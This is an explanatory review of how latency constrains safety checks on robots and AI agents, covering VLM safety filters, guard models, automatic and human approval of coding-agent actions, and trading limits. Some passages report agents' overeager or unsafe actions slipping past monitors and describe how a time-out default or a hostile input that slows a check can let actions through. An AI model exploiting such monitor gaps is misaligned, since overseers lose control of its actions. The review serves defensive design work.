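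A filter that follows written rules is more flexible. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), users can write a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle", and the filter combines it with the camera images. A small network called a critic then estimates whether the robot could still follow the rule after the proposed movement. If not, the filter replaces the movement.

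It has two ways of doing this. In the fast mode, a second network supplies a safe movement directly, and the whole check takes about 43 milliseconds, 42 of them for processing the images and the sentence. In the sampling mode, the filter draws up to 200 possible movements and picks the safe one closest to the original. This takes about 220 milliseconds, more than four times the budget. The table compares the two modes over 50 scenes per task:

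| Task | Measure | No filter | Fast mode | Sampling mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | Runs with a collision | 76% | 44% | 46% |
| Placing a block | Runs completed | 100% | 46% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | Runs with a collision | 84% | 66% | 72% |
| Wiping a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 5% | 6% |

The extra time did not make the robot safer on these tasks. It helped more with stacking three blocks in a given order, where the sampling mode completed 52% of runs and the fast mode 33%.

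The filter follows the rule to some extent. When a controller deliberately steered the arm towards objects in the block-placing task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and a permitted one in 74%. With objects that the filter had not seen in training, collisions with the forbidden one rose to 52%. Tabbara and colleagues trace many failures to the main camera, which has no depth information, so the filter can't distinguish an arm touching a bottle from one passing behind it. The filter also needs a person to write the rule. It can enforce "avoid the wine bottle", but it does not infer that a bottle at the edge of a table needs extra room.

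Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether general VLMs could recognize broken rules, using 250 images in which the robot had broken a rule and 250 in which it hadn't. The best of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 56.4% of the violations, and two models recognized none. These models would therefore be weak safety checks even if they answered instantly.

### Letting a slow model write the rules

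CORE, the system of Ravichandran and colleagues, works out the safety rules as the robot travels. From a camera image, a VLM generates written reasoning and a list of safe and unsafe areas in a fixed format. For example, ON(floor) marks the floor as safe, AROUND(wet_floor_sign) marks the area around the sign as unsafe, and BETWEEN can mark the gaps in a line of traffic cones as unsafe. Other programs find these objects in the image and transfer the areas to a map of the floor, and a barrier function keeps the robot out of the unsafe ones.

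Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and neighbourhood. In half of the 60 runs, the planner tried to send the robot somewhere it should not go. CORE handled 28 of these 30 runs correctly. With rules that a language model wrote beforehand, without seeing the place, the robot handled only 5. A filter that only kept the robot away from obstacles handled none, because a forbidden path, such as the gap between two cones, may have nothing physical blocking it. In a laboratory, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot using CORE completed 26 of 30 runs correctly, and most of its failures came from locating objects wrongly.

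They also measured how well different VLMs wrote such rules for 100 images on a data-centre graphics card:

| Model | Safe areas correct | Unsafe areas correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s |
| Gemma 3 27B, no written reasoning | 61% | 77% | 2.8 s |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s |

Qwen3-VL, which reasons at length before answering, was the slowest model and did worse than Gemma 3 27B. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the long reasoning did harm. Comparing the two rows for Gemma 3 27B is a fairer test because only the instructions changed. Leaving out the written reasoning made it 1.3 seconds faster but lowered its score by 30 percentage points on safe areas and 8 on unsafe ones.

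None of these models is fast enough to check every command, since CORE sends one every 0.1 seconds. While Gemma 3 27B processes one image, the barrier function corrects about 41 commands using the previous map. This works only if a map update never suddenly marks the robot's current position as unsafe, which Ravichandran and colleagues state as an assumption. The system therefore has to recognize each unsafe area before the robot enters it, and this deadline depends on how far away the area is and how fast the robot is moving.

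CORE missed this deadline in two of the 60 simulated runs. The VLM overlooked the hazard in the critical images and wrote the correct rules for later images, after the robot had already acted unsafely.

Ravichandran and colleagues therefore calculate how many times the robot can check an area before reaching it, and derive a guarantee that 90% of journeys stay safe if their estimate of the detection rate is right. Driving slowly gives the model time to finish a run, and further runs make the check more accurate. Suppose an unsafe area is 4 metres away. At 1 metre per second, the robot arrives before Gemma 3 27B has finished a single run. At 0.5 metres per second, there is time for one full run, and at 0.25 there is time for three. If each run independently caught 85% of unsafe areas, the chance of missing one would be 15% after one run and 0.3% after three. In practice, an area that is hard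 to recognize in one image is often hard to recognize in the next, so the real gain is smaller, and the researchers lower their assumed detection rate to allow for this.

### A quick screen that calls a slower judge

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents HD-Guard, a monitor for household robots that saves time by using its slow model only for doubtful cases. A model with 9 billion weights processes the video and labels the scene green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once. A yellow label calls a larger reasoning model, while the first model keeps processing the video so it can still stop the robot if the scene turns red.

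Their test, which gives the paper its name, consists of 438 simulated or computer-generated videos of robots doing something dangerous. For each video, people marked when the danger first became visible, the point of no return and the moment of impact. They set the deadline for a warning 200 milliseconds before the point of no return, to leave time to intervene. The table shows when three of the systems gave their warnings:

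| Time of warning | HD-Guard | GPT-5.1 | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visible danger | 25% | 38% | 54% |
| In time to intervene | 15% | 14% | 22% |
| In the last 200 ms before the point of no return | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Between the point of no return and the impact | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| After the impact or never | 32% | 29% | 9% |

All three systems performed poorly, and GPT-5.1 and the other commercial model tested date from 2025. Every video contains a hazard, so the test can't measure how often a system would stop a robot that was doing nothing wrong. The many warnings before any visible danger suggest that such unnecessary stops would be common.

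The table also seems to leave out computing time, because it uses the moment in the video that a system marks as dangerous. HD-Guard took an average of 3.10 seconds to respond, about half as long as a larger model that watched everything by itself. The quick screen alone took 3.07 seconds, so it accounts for most of the delay. Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard partly offsets this delay because it tends to warn 2.39 seconds early. That still leaves an average delay of about 0.7 seconds, and they note elsewhere that hazards in such settings typically develop within one second.

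A model that judges scenes well may not give the earliest warnings. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLMs by having them label almost 35,000 images from recorded robot journeys. Qwen was best at telling safe scenes from unsafe ones, but InternVL was better at early warnings in several set-ups.

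### How latency limits speed

The stopping-distance rule, with the model's time L in place of the brake delay, shows how fast a robot can move with such a check. For a hazard that the robot can recognize from a distance d, and brakes that slow it at a rate a, the rule requires

v × L + v²/2a ≤ d

Solving for the speed gives

v = a(√(L² + 2d/a) − L)

The speeds in the following table come from this formula, and none of the papers reports them. They assume a hazard recognizable from 5 metres and brakes that slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. The last column doubles L for the worst case, in which a hazard comes into view just after the model has taken an image.

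| Time per run | Example | Top speed, one run | Top speed, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | A filter that uses its whole 20 Hz cycle | 4.4 m/s | 4.3 m/s |
| 2.2 s | Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| 3.1 s | HD-Guard | 1.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 4.1 s | Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 26.6 s | Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.19 m/s | 0.09 m/s |

With Gemma 3 27B, the robot can move at a slow walking pace. With Qwen3-VL, it would take more than four minutes to travel a 50-metre corridor, even at the higher of the two speeds. A newer model that wrote equally good rules in half a second would let the robot move at about 3.6 metres per second, faster than most indoor robots need to go.

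For slow models, the top speed is close to d/L, the distance at which the sign becomes readable divided by the model's latency, so better brakes hardly help. A camera that made the sign readable from 10 metres would nearly double the robot's top speed. The formula assumes that the hazard doesn't move and that the model is always right. It allows a higher speed with Gemma 3 12B than with Gemma 3 27B, partly because the 12B model is smaller, even though the 12B model got a third of the unsafe areas wrong.

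### Checking each action or updating the rules

A check that approves every command must finish within one control cycle. If CORE's robot waited 4.1 seconds for approval before each 0.1-second movement, it would stand still about 98% of the time. A model that only updates the rules can take longer, provided it finishes before the robot reaches anything the current rules don't cover. The filter that enforces the rules must still finish within every cycle.

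A check on each action can also be slowest when the planned action looks unsafe. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested a filter that tries out a robot arm's next movements in an exact copy of the simulation. If they look safe, the check takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. If not, the filter tries 15 alternatives, which takes 5 to 8 seconds on average and up to 12.4. The arm needs a new decision every 0.25 seconds. In the main tests, the filter raised the share of runs without a safety violation by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points, but only because the simulation paused while the filter ran.

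Bolla also trained faster networks to replace the simulation. They detected dangerous situations fairly well but were barely better than chance at identifying the safe movements in them. Such a network could trigger a stop but would be poor at choosing what the robot should do instead.

Running the slow model before the arm moves avoids the time limit. In Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, a vision-language model identifies the hazardous object once, at the start. A much simpler program then tracks the object in the camera image, and a safety filter uses a barrier function to keep the gripper, wrist and forearm away from it. The barrier calculation takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cycles on a laptop processor. In simulations with still and moving hazards, collisions fell from 66% of runs to 27% with the filter. A real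 arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

Agarwal and Raghunathan list several conditions that the theoretical guarantee requires but the real system does not meet, such as exact knowledge of where the hazard is. If no permitted command exists, the filter sends the VLA's original command, which may be dangerous. KNOWS makes an emergency stop instead, which is usually the better default for an arm.

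*SafeLoop* (2026) also works at two speeds. It predicts how likely a hazard is and how soon it will occur, and it can move the robot back to an earlier safe position. The predicted time to the hazard shows whether there is time to ask a slower model.

The knife is difficult for all of these filters because the danger depends on who receives it, which a forbidden area cannot describe. A designer could write the rule in advance, but a fast program would then have to recognize knives and children reliably. The robot could instead stop before handing over anything sharp and wait for a slow model to approve it. An arm can usually hold a knife still for four seconds without harm, so a slow check on this single action is practical. It would be too slow for a robot already swinging the knife towards a chopping board when a child reaches in.

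### Old rules and sudden hazards

Rules written by a slow model can become outdated while a fast filter still enforces them perfectly. For example, in Park and colleagues' tests, the filter with a fixed obstacle position prevented few collisions once the obstacle moved.

CORE's map can also be slow to register changes, because it gives old observations as much weight as new ones. It keeps a patch of floor open as long as at least half of the observations of that patch marked it safe. Suppose ten images showed a dry floor before someone put out a wet-floor sign. If every image contributed equally, the system would need eleven images with the sign to close the patch, which would take about 45 seconds at one image every 4.1 seconds. Discounting old observations would shorten this delay but make the map more sensitive to single errors. Ravichandran and colleagues leave surroundings that change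 over time to future work.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether camera images are still current by comparing them with how the robot has just moved. If the images are too old to recover from, the robot starts a safe-failure procedure of limited length. This check catches a frozen or delayed camera, but it would not detect that someone had put out a sign.

A designer can also treat all floor as forbidden until the model has cleared it. The barrier function then slows the robot as it nears the edge of the cleared area, so a late answer delays the robot but does not create a danger. With CORE's value of α and 5 metres of cleared floor ahead, the robot could start at 1.25 metres per second. If no new answer came for 4.1 seconds, it would slow to about 0.45 metres per second. This approach meets CORE's assumption for hazards that were already present.

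It does not help with a hazard that appears on floor the model has already cleared. A child can run into the robot's path in much less time than any of these VLMs needs, so a fast filter has to deal with the child without understanding the scene, for instance by avoiding everything that moves. Even the fast programs can be too slow. Agarwal and Raghunathan's tracker measures the hazard's position every quarter of a second. The hazards in the simulations moved at 5 centimetres per second, so they covered just over a centimetre between measurements. A hand moving at 2 metres per second, the speed used in the light-curtain standard, would cover half a metre.

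### What the timing figures leave out

Many of these results come from simulations that pause during the safety check. Tabbara and colleagues state that theirs did so in sampling mode, so the delay did not affect that mode's scores. A real arm would have kept moving for four cycles before the filter's result arrived. The recordings that Farooq and colleagues used have a similar limitation, because a warning could not change what the robot did next. CORE's tests reveal more about the effects of lateness, because the robot's surroundings evidently kept changing during the check and some rules arrived too late.

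Most of the papers also report average times, but a guarantee depends on the longest time. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Similarly, a filter that runs 20 times a second and is late once in a thousand runs is late 72 times an hour. Agarwal and Raghunathan's figure of 2.2 milliseconds covers 99% of cycles, so about one cycle every five seconds takes longer. Such a cycle would have to take more than 20 times as long to miss the 50-millisecond limit. KNOWS has a smaller margin of 0.7 milliseconds.

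How misleading an average is depends on the kind of computation. Tabbara and colleagues' fast mode performs the same operations at every step, and it took about 43 milliseconds, varying by only about half a millisecond. An engineer could plausibly find an upper bound for that time, although a robot's onboard computer would probably be slower than the data-centre graphics card Tabbara and colleagues used. The VLMs in CORE write text of varying length, so the designer would have to use the time-out for L, rather than the average, to set a safe speed. With a 10-second time-out, the robot in the speed table could move at about 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.1, even if nearly every answer took 4 seconds.

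## Safety checks on software agents

A robot arm holding a knife can wait four seconds for a safety check, and most software agents can wait far longer. A software agent is a program in which a language model acts through other programs, for example by editing files, running commands or sending email. If a coding agent needs approval to delete a folder, the folder will normally still be there when the check finishes. The check can therefore take as long as necessary, and blocking the action in the meantime only slows the agent down.

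Safety checks often add little delay. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can act freely, and a separate agent reviews only the actions that reach outside it. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7. If each review took five seconds, the reviews would take an hour in total, or about a third of a second per action averaged over all 10,000.

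An approval can still become stale. If a colleague adds files to a folder after the check but before the agent deletes it, the agent will delete files that nobody examined. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The usual remedy is to tie the approval to the exact state that was checked, and to have a fast program confirm just before the action that nothing has changed.

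In other settings, conditions change while an agent waits for permission to act. Share prices move, auctions close, and an intruder in a company's network keeps copying files. When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency can fall far enough within seconds for automatic relays to disconnect customers. A voice agent that pauses for five seconds before every sentence will lose the caller, but it cannot take back a sentence the caller has already heard. Even without a check to slow them down, agents fail most timed web tasks.

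### Before, alongside or afterwards

A check that runs before an action blocks it until the check has finished. A check that runs alongside an action lets it start and cancels it if something is wrong. A check that runs afterwards reviews the finished work and undoes what it rejects.

The choice between blocking and cancelling depends on what waiting costs and how harm builds up. Suppose a check takes c seconds and stops a share p of all actions. Each second of waiting costs w. A dangerous action does an amount of harm H as soon as it starts, and the harm then grows by h per second until the check cancels it. The average costs per action are

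blocking: w × c

alongside: p × (H + h × c)

Dangerous actions that the check misses do the same harm whether or not the agent waits for it, so they don't affect the comparison. If all the harm comes at once, h is zero, and blocking is worthwhile for any check shorter than pH/w. Suppose one action in a thousand would do $10,000 of damage. A check can then take up to ten minutes if waiting costs a dollar a minute, as it might for a coding agent, but only 10 milliseconds if waiting costs $1,000 a second, as it might in a fast market.

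If the harm starts at zero and only grows with time, c drops out of the comparison. Blocking is then better whenever w is less than p × h, however slow the check is. Checking afterwards lets the harm grow for longer and adds the work of undoing the action, so it suits actions that do little harm in the meantime.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | How harm grows | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
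| Editing a file under version control | Yes | Hardly at all | Afterwards |
| Renting cloud computers | Yes, except for the money already spent | Steadily | Alongside |
| Emailing customer records to a stranger | No | At once | Before |
| Disconnecting a laptop that may be infected | Yes | Mostly through waiting | Afterwards |

The laptop differs from the other cases because disconnecting it protects the network. A fast rule can do this at once, and a slow model can then work out whether to reconnect it.

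Current products follow much of this pattern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic approval system for the company's coding agent. The system doesn't check edits inside the user's project, partly because version control keeps the old text and people can review the changes. It does check shell commands and changes elsewhere on the computer before they run. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated reviewer that looks for serious bugs in finished code.

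According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the company uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its reasoning-based check should assess. It sometimes runs that check in parallel so that users don't have to wait but the company can still intervene.

How well this works depends on what the user has already received. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that a check on a user's request can often run while the main model works, but a check on the answer may mean delaying text that is ready to show. Designers can also make an action easier to cancel. If an email program holds every message for 30 seconds before sending it, a slow check can run in that time without delaying the agent's other work.

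### How long current checks take

The fastest of these checks are guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *RealGuard* (2026) gives a latency of 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that writes only about three tokens. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning first, takes 792 milliseconds. RealGuard's own model takes 57 milliseconds because it uses latent reasoning, extra internal steps that are not turned into text. It was also slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner at judging users' requests.

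Times from different papers are hard to compare. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports 4,408 milliseconds for the same 8-billion-weight version of GuardReasoner, more than five times the figure in RealGuard. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) warns against direct comparisons because hardware and the number of requests processed together differ. The ratios within each paper are more informative. In all three papers, guards with latent reasoning were many times faster than guards that write their reasoning out.

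Checks that use a general-purpose model take seconds. OpenAI publishes times for two of its own. One, in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, examines whether an agent's tool calls serve the user's request. The other, in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, looks for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The GPT-5 models in the table reason before they answer, and the GPT-4.1 models do not:

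| Model | Tool calls: median | Tool calls: 95th percentile | Jailbreaks: median | Jailbreaks: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.5 s | 2.6 s | 1.5 s | 2.1 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 s | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 4.2 s |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 s | 6.7 s | 7.4 s | 12.2 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.9 s | 9.0 s | 7.1 s | 11.6 s |

If an agent makes 20 tool calls in one task and the delays are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one check takes longer than the 95th percentile.

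Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building office agents, allows much less time. Before an agent uses a tool, Copilot Studio can ask an outside security system for approval, which has one second to respond. If no answer arrives, the agent by default continues as if it had approval, though administrators can choose to block the action instead. Every median in OpenAI's table is above one second, so with that default, most answers from a check that slow would arrive after the agent had acted.

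*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex blocks an action when its reviewer runs out of time. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that Codex distinguishes time-outs from denials and tells the agent that a time-out alone does not prove the action unsafe. This distinction makes sense because the agent should look for a safer route after a denial, but may only need to ask again after a time-out.

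As with physical machines, the right default depends on whether doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing is usually safe for an agent about to send an email or delete a file, so Microsoft's default puts the agent's speed ahead of the check. Under that default, anything that slows the check down, including a hostile input that makes it reason for longer, can let an action through.

### Human approval

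Human approval is the slowest of these checks. An attentive person might need ten seconds to read a command, and a request made at midnight may wait until morning. OpenAI recommends pausing for approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. Most office work can tolerate these delays if the agent doesn't ask too often. At ten seconds each, the 720 reviews in the Codex sample would take a person two hours.

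People often approve permission requests quickly, apparently because they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

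Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The testers worked in an environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with access to a live database. Low stakes do not explain the decline over a session as well, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

People review an agent's decisions better when it asks them less often, and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality, not its safety, but they show that people read the plans. So a designer who wants human judgement should ask for it on only a few decisions, while there is still time to wait for an answer.

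### Does longer reasoning improve safety judgments?

In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and has it reason about them before it answers. The company reported that models trained this way refused more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. In another study, from January 2025, OpenAI found that the share of successful attacks on its o1 models often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, but not where the rules were open to interpretation.

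Later results are more mixed. The clearest gains come when a model has to work out what is going on. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines facts scattered through a long text. More reasoning effort made OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b safer, especially when the facts were harder to combine, but the gains shrank as the effort increased.

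Reasoning can make a guard model more accurate overall but less useful as a safety check. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to classify text as safe or unsafe. With reasoning, the model was more accurate overall but flagged 15.3% of harmless texts. At that rate, it would wrongly stop about 110 of 720 harmless actions. When they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

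Reasoning made the model more certain, including when it was wrong. In one example, a Llama model first gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by reasoning. A strict threshold can screen out uncertain alarms, but not confident mistakes. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores produced with and without reasoning kept the strengths of each, though this check takes as long as the reasoning does.

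Claude Code's approval check uses reasoning to remove false alarms. A fast filter writes a single token, yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model looks again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages:

| Check | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Staged data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
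| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The design saves time because more than nine in ten harmless actions get through after one token. The reasoning stage sees only actions that the filter has blocked, so it can release a dangerous action but cannot catch one that the filter let through. The increase in misses therefore does not show that reasoning makes the model a worse judge. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

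In OpenAI's own tests, reasoning did not improve jailbreak detection. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, GPT-4.1 caught every jailbreak and GPT-5 caught 99.7%, although GPT-5 took more than twice as long. On tool calls, GPT-5 caught 58% at that threshold and the other three models caught none. This gap may overstate GPT-5's advantage, because the test had only 97 harmless examples. A single false alarm therefore exceeds 1%, and one unlucky example could have produced the zeros. OpenAI also found that leaving out the check's written explanation cut the median delay by 40% on average without making detection worse.

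Training can provide part of the benefit of reasoning at run time. The guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* was trained on examples with written reasoning, and it scored 5.4 points higher than Llama Guard 3 even when it ran with no reasoning steps. Six latent steps added another 2.9 points and raised the time from 236 to 342 milliseconds. The guard also tolerates interruption well, since its accuracy declines gradually as the designer removes steps.

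A guard that writes out its reasoning can fail completely when its time is cut. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 50 hostile and 50 harmless prompts. All three were nearly perfect with a limit of 500 tokens, but with a limit of 16 they used every token on reasoning and returned an empty answer. A system that counted an empty answer as "safe" would have let every attack through. A developer who sets a low limit to save money could easily miss this failure, because it may not produce an error message.

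Most of these tests measure judgement without a running clock. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models on 36 difficult tasks in a simulated world that kept moving while they reasoned. Raising the effort from medium to the next level worsened every model's safety score. For one model, Fable, progress per decision rose only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres, while response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. The earlier results are a better guide for agents whose environment does not change while they reason.

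### Trading limits and Knight Capital

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before they reach the exchange. Their systems must reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, its size or its repetition within a short time suggests an error. Each check compares a few stored numbers, which a computer can do in microseconds.

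On 1 August 2012, trading software running without safety checks lost the American share dealer Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $170,000 per second. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, a technician had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an old program, which a new type of order restarted. That program no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Starting from 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares that it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own.

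The account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million per second, so they would have reached the limit in about a second. Neither a person nor any of the reasoning-based checks in OpenAI's table could have stopped the orders that quickly.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while it was happening by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers run the old program too. The exchanges later cancelled trades in only six stocks, which left most of the damage in place.

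A slow check would have been useful before the market opened. Knight had installed the software over several days before the launch, and no second technician reviewed the work. On the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, starting about 90 minutes before trading began. A model that needed ten minutes to reason could have compared the eight servers or read the emails in time, although it would still have had to recognize what they meant.

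Fixed limits don't prevent mistaken trades that fall below them. A $2 million limit would have let Knight's faulty program build up $2 million of unwanted shares, and it would not stop an agent from buying $1 million of shares after misreading a news report. The limit caps the damage while a slower process finds the mistake. It is harder to find a number that caps the damage from an agent that emails customers or changes medical records, since one message or change can do all the harm.

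### A slow model above a fast rule

Trading firms set their limits in advance and let a program enforce them. In *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, Zakerian (2026) tested whether language models could adjust such a program while it runs. In the study's simulation, vehicles send computing tasks to roadside servers. Some tasks are time-critical, such as detecting obstacles, and others are not, such as updating maps.

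A fixed rule assigns every task. It collects tasks in batches of 40, puts the time-critical ones ahead of the rest, sorts each group by deadline and gives each task to the server that can finish it soonest. Language models don't assign tasks, but once per batch they can change settings such as how to break ties or how far to put off less urgent work. If the models haven't replied, the rule continues with the previous settings.

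Without any language model, the rule completed 90.2% of time-critical tasks on time, compared with 83.8% for the best of 15 other methods. Most of the gain came from looking at 40 tasks together and putting the urgent ones first. This delayed less urgent tasks, only 73.1% of which were finished on time. Under steady load, adding language models did not improve the results.

Zakerian then added a sudden surge of 40 urgent tasks with tight deadlines, as when many vehicles reach a busy junction together. The table gives the share of time-critical tasks completed on time:

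| Condition | Fixed rule | With language models setting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Surge of urgent tasks | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| Failure of a server | 88.1% | 88.2% |

The gain during the surge is statistically significant but amounts to about one extra task in 190. A scheduler with perfect knowledge of the future could have completed about 83% of tasks, so the models achieved less than a tenth of the possible improvement. A simple learning program that controlled some of the same settings gained nothing. The difference after a server failure could easily be due to chance.

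Even this small gain may overstate the benefit in real use. A call to the model took 3.0 seconds on average and more than 4.3 seconds in one case in twenty. Zakerian notes that at realistic rates the reply would come too late for the group of tasks it was meant for. The main comparison apparently leaves out this loss, because it used stored replies and measured delay separately. As with the slow rule updates in robots, new settings would often reflect conditions that had already changed. This matters most during a surge, because the old settings were chosen for normal traffic.
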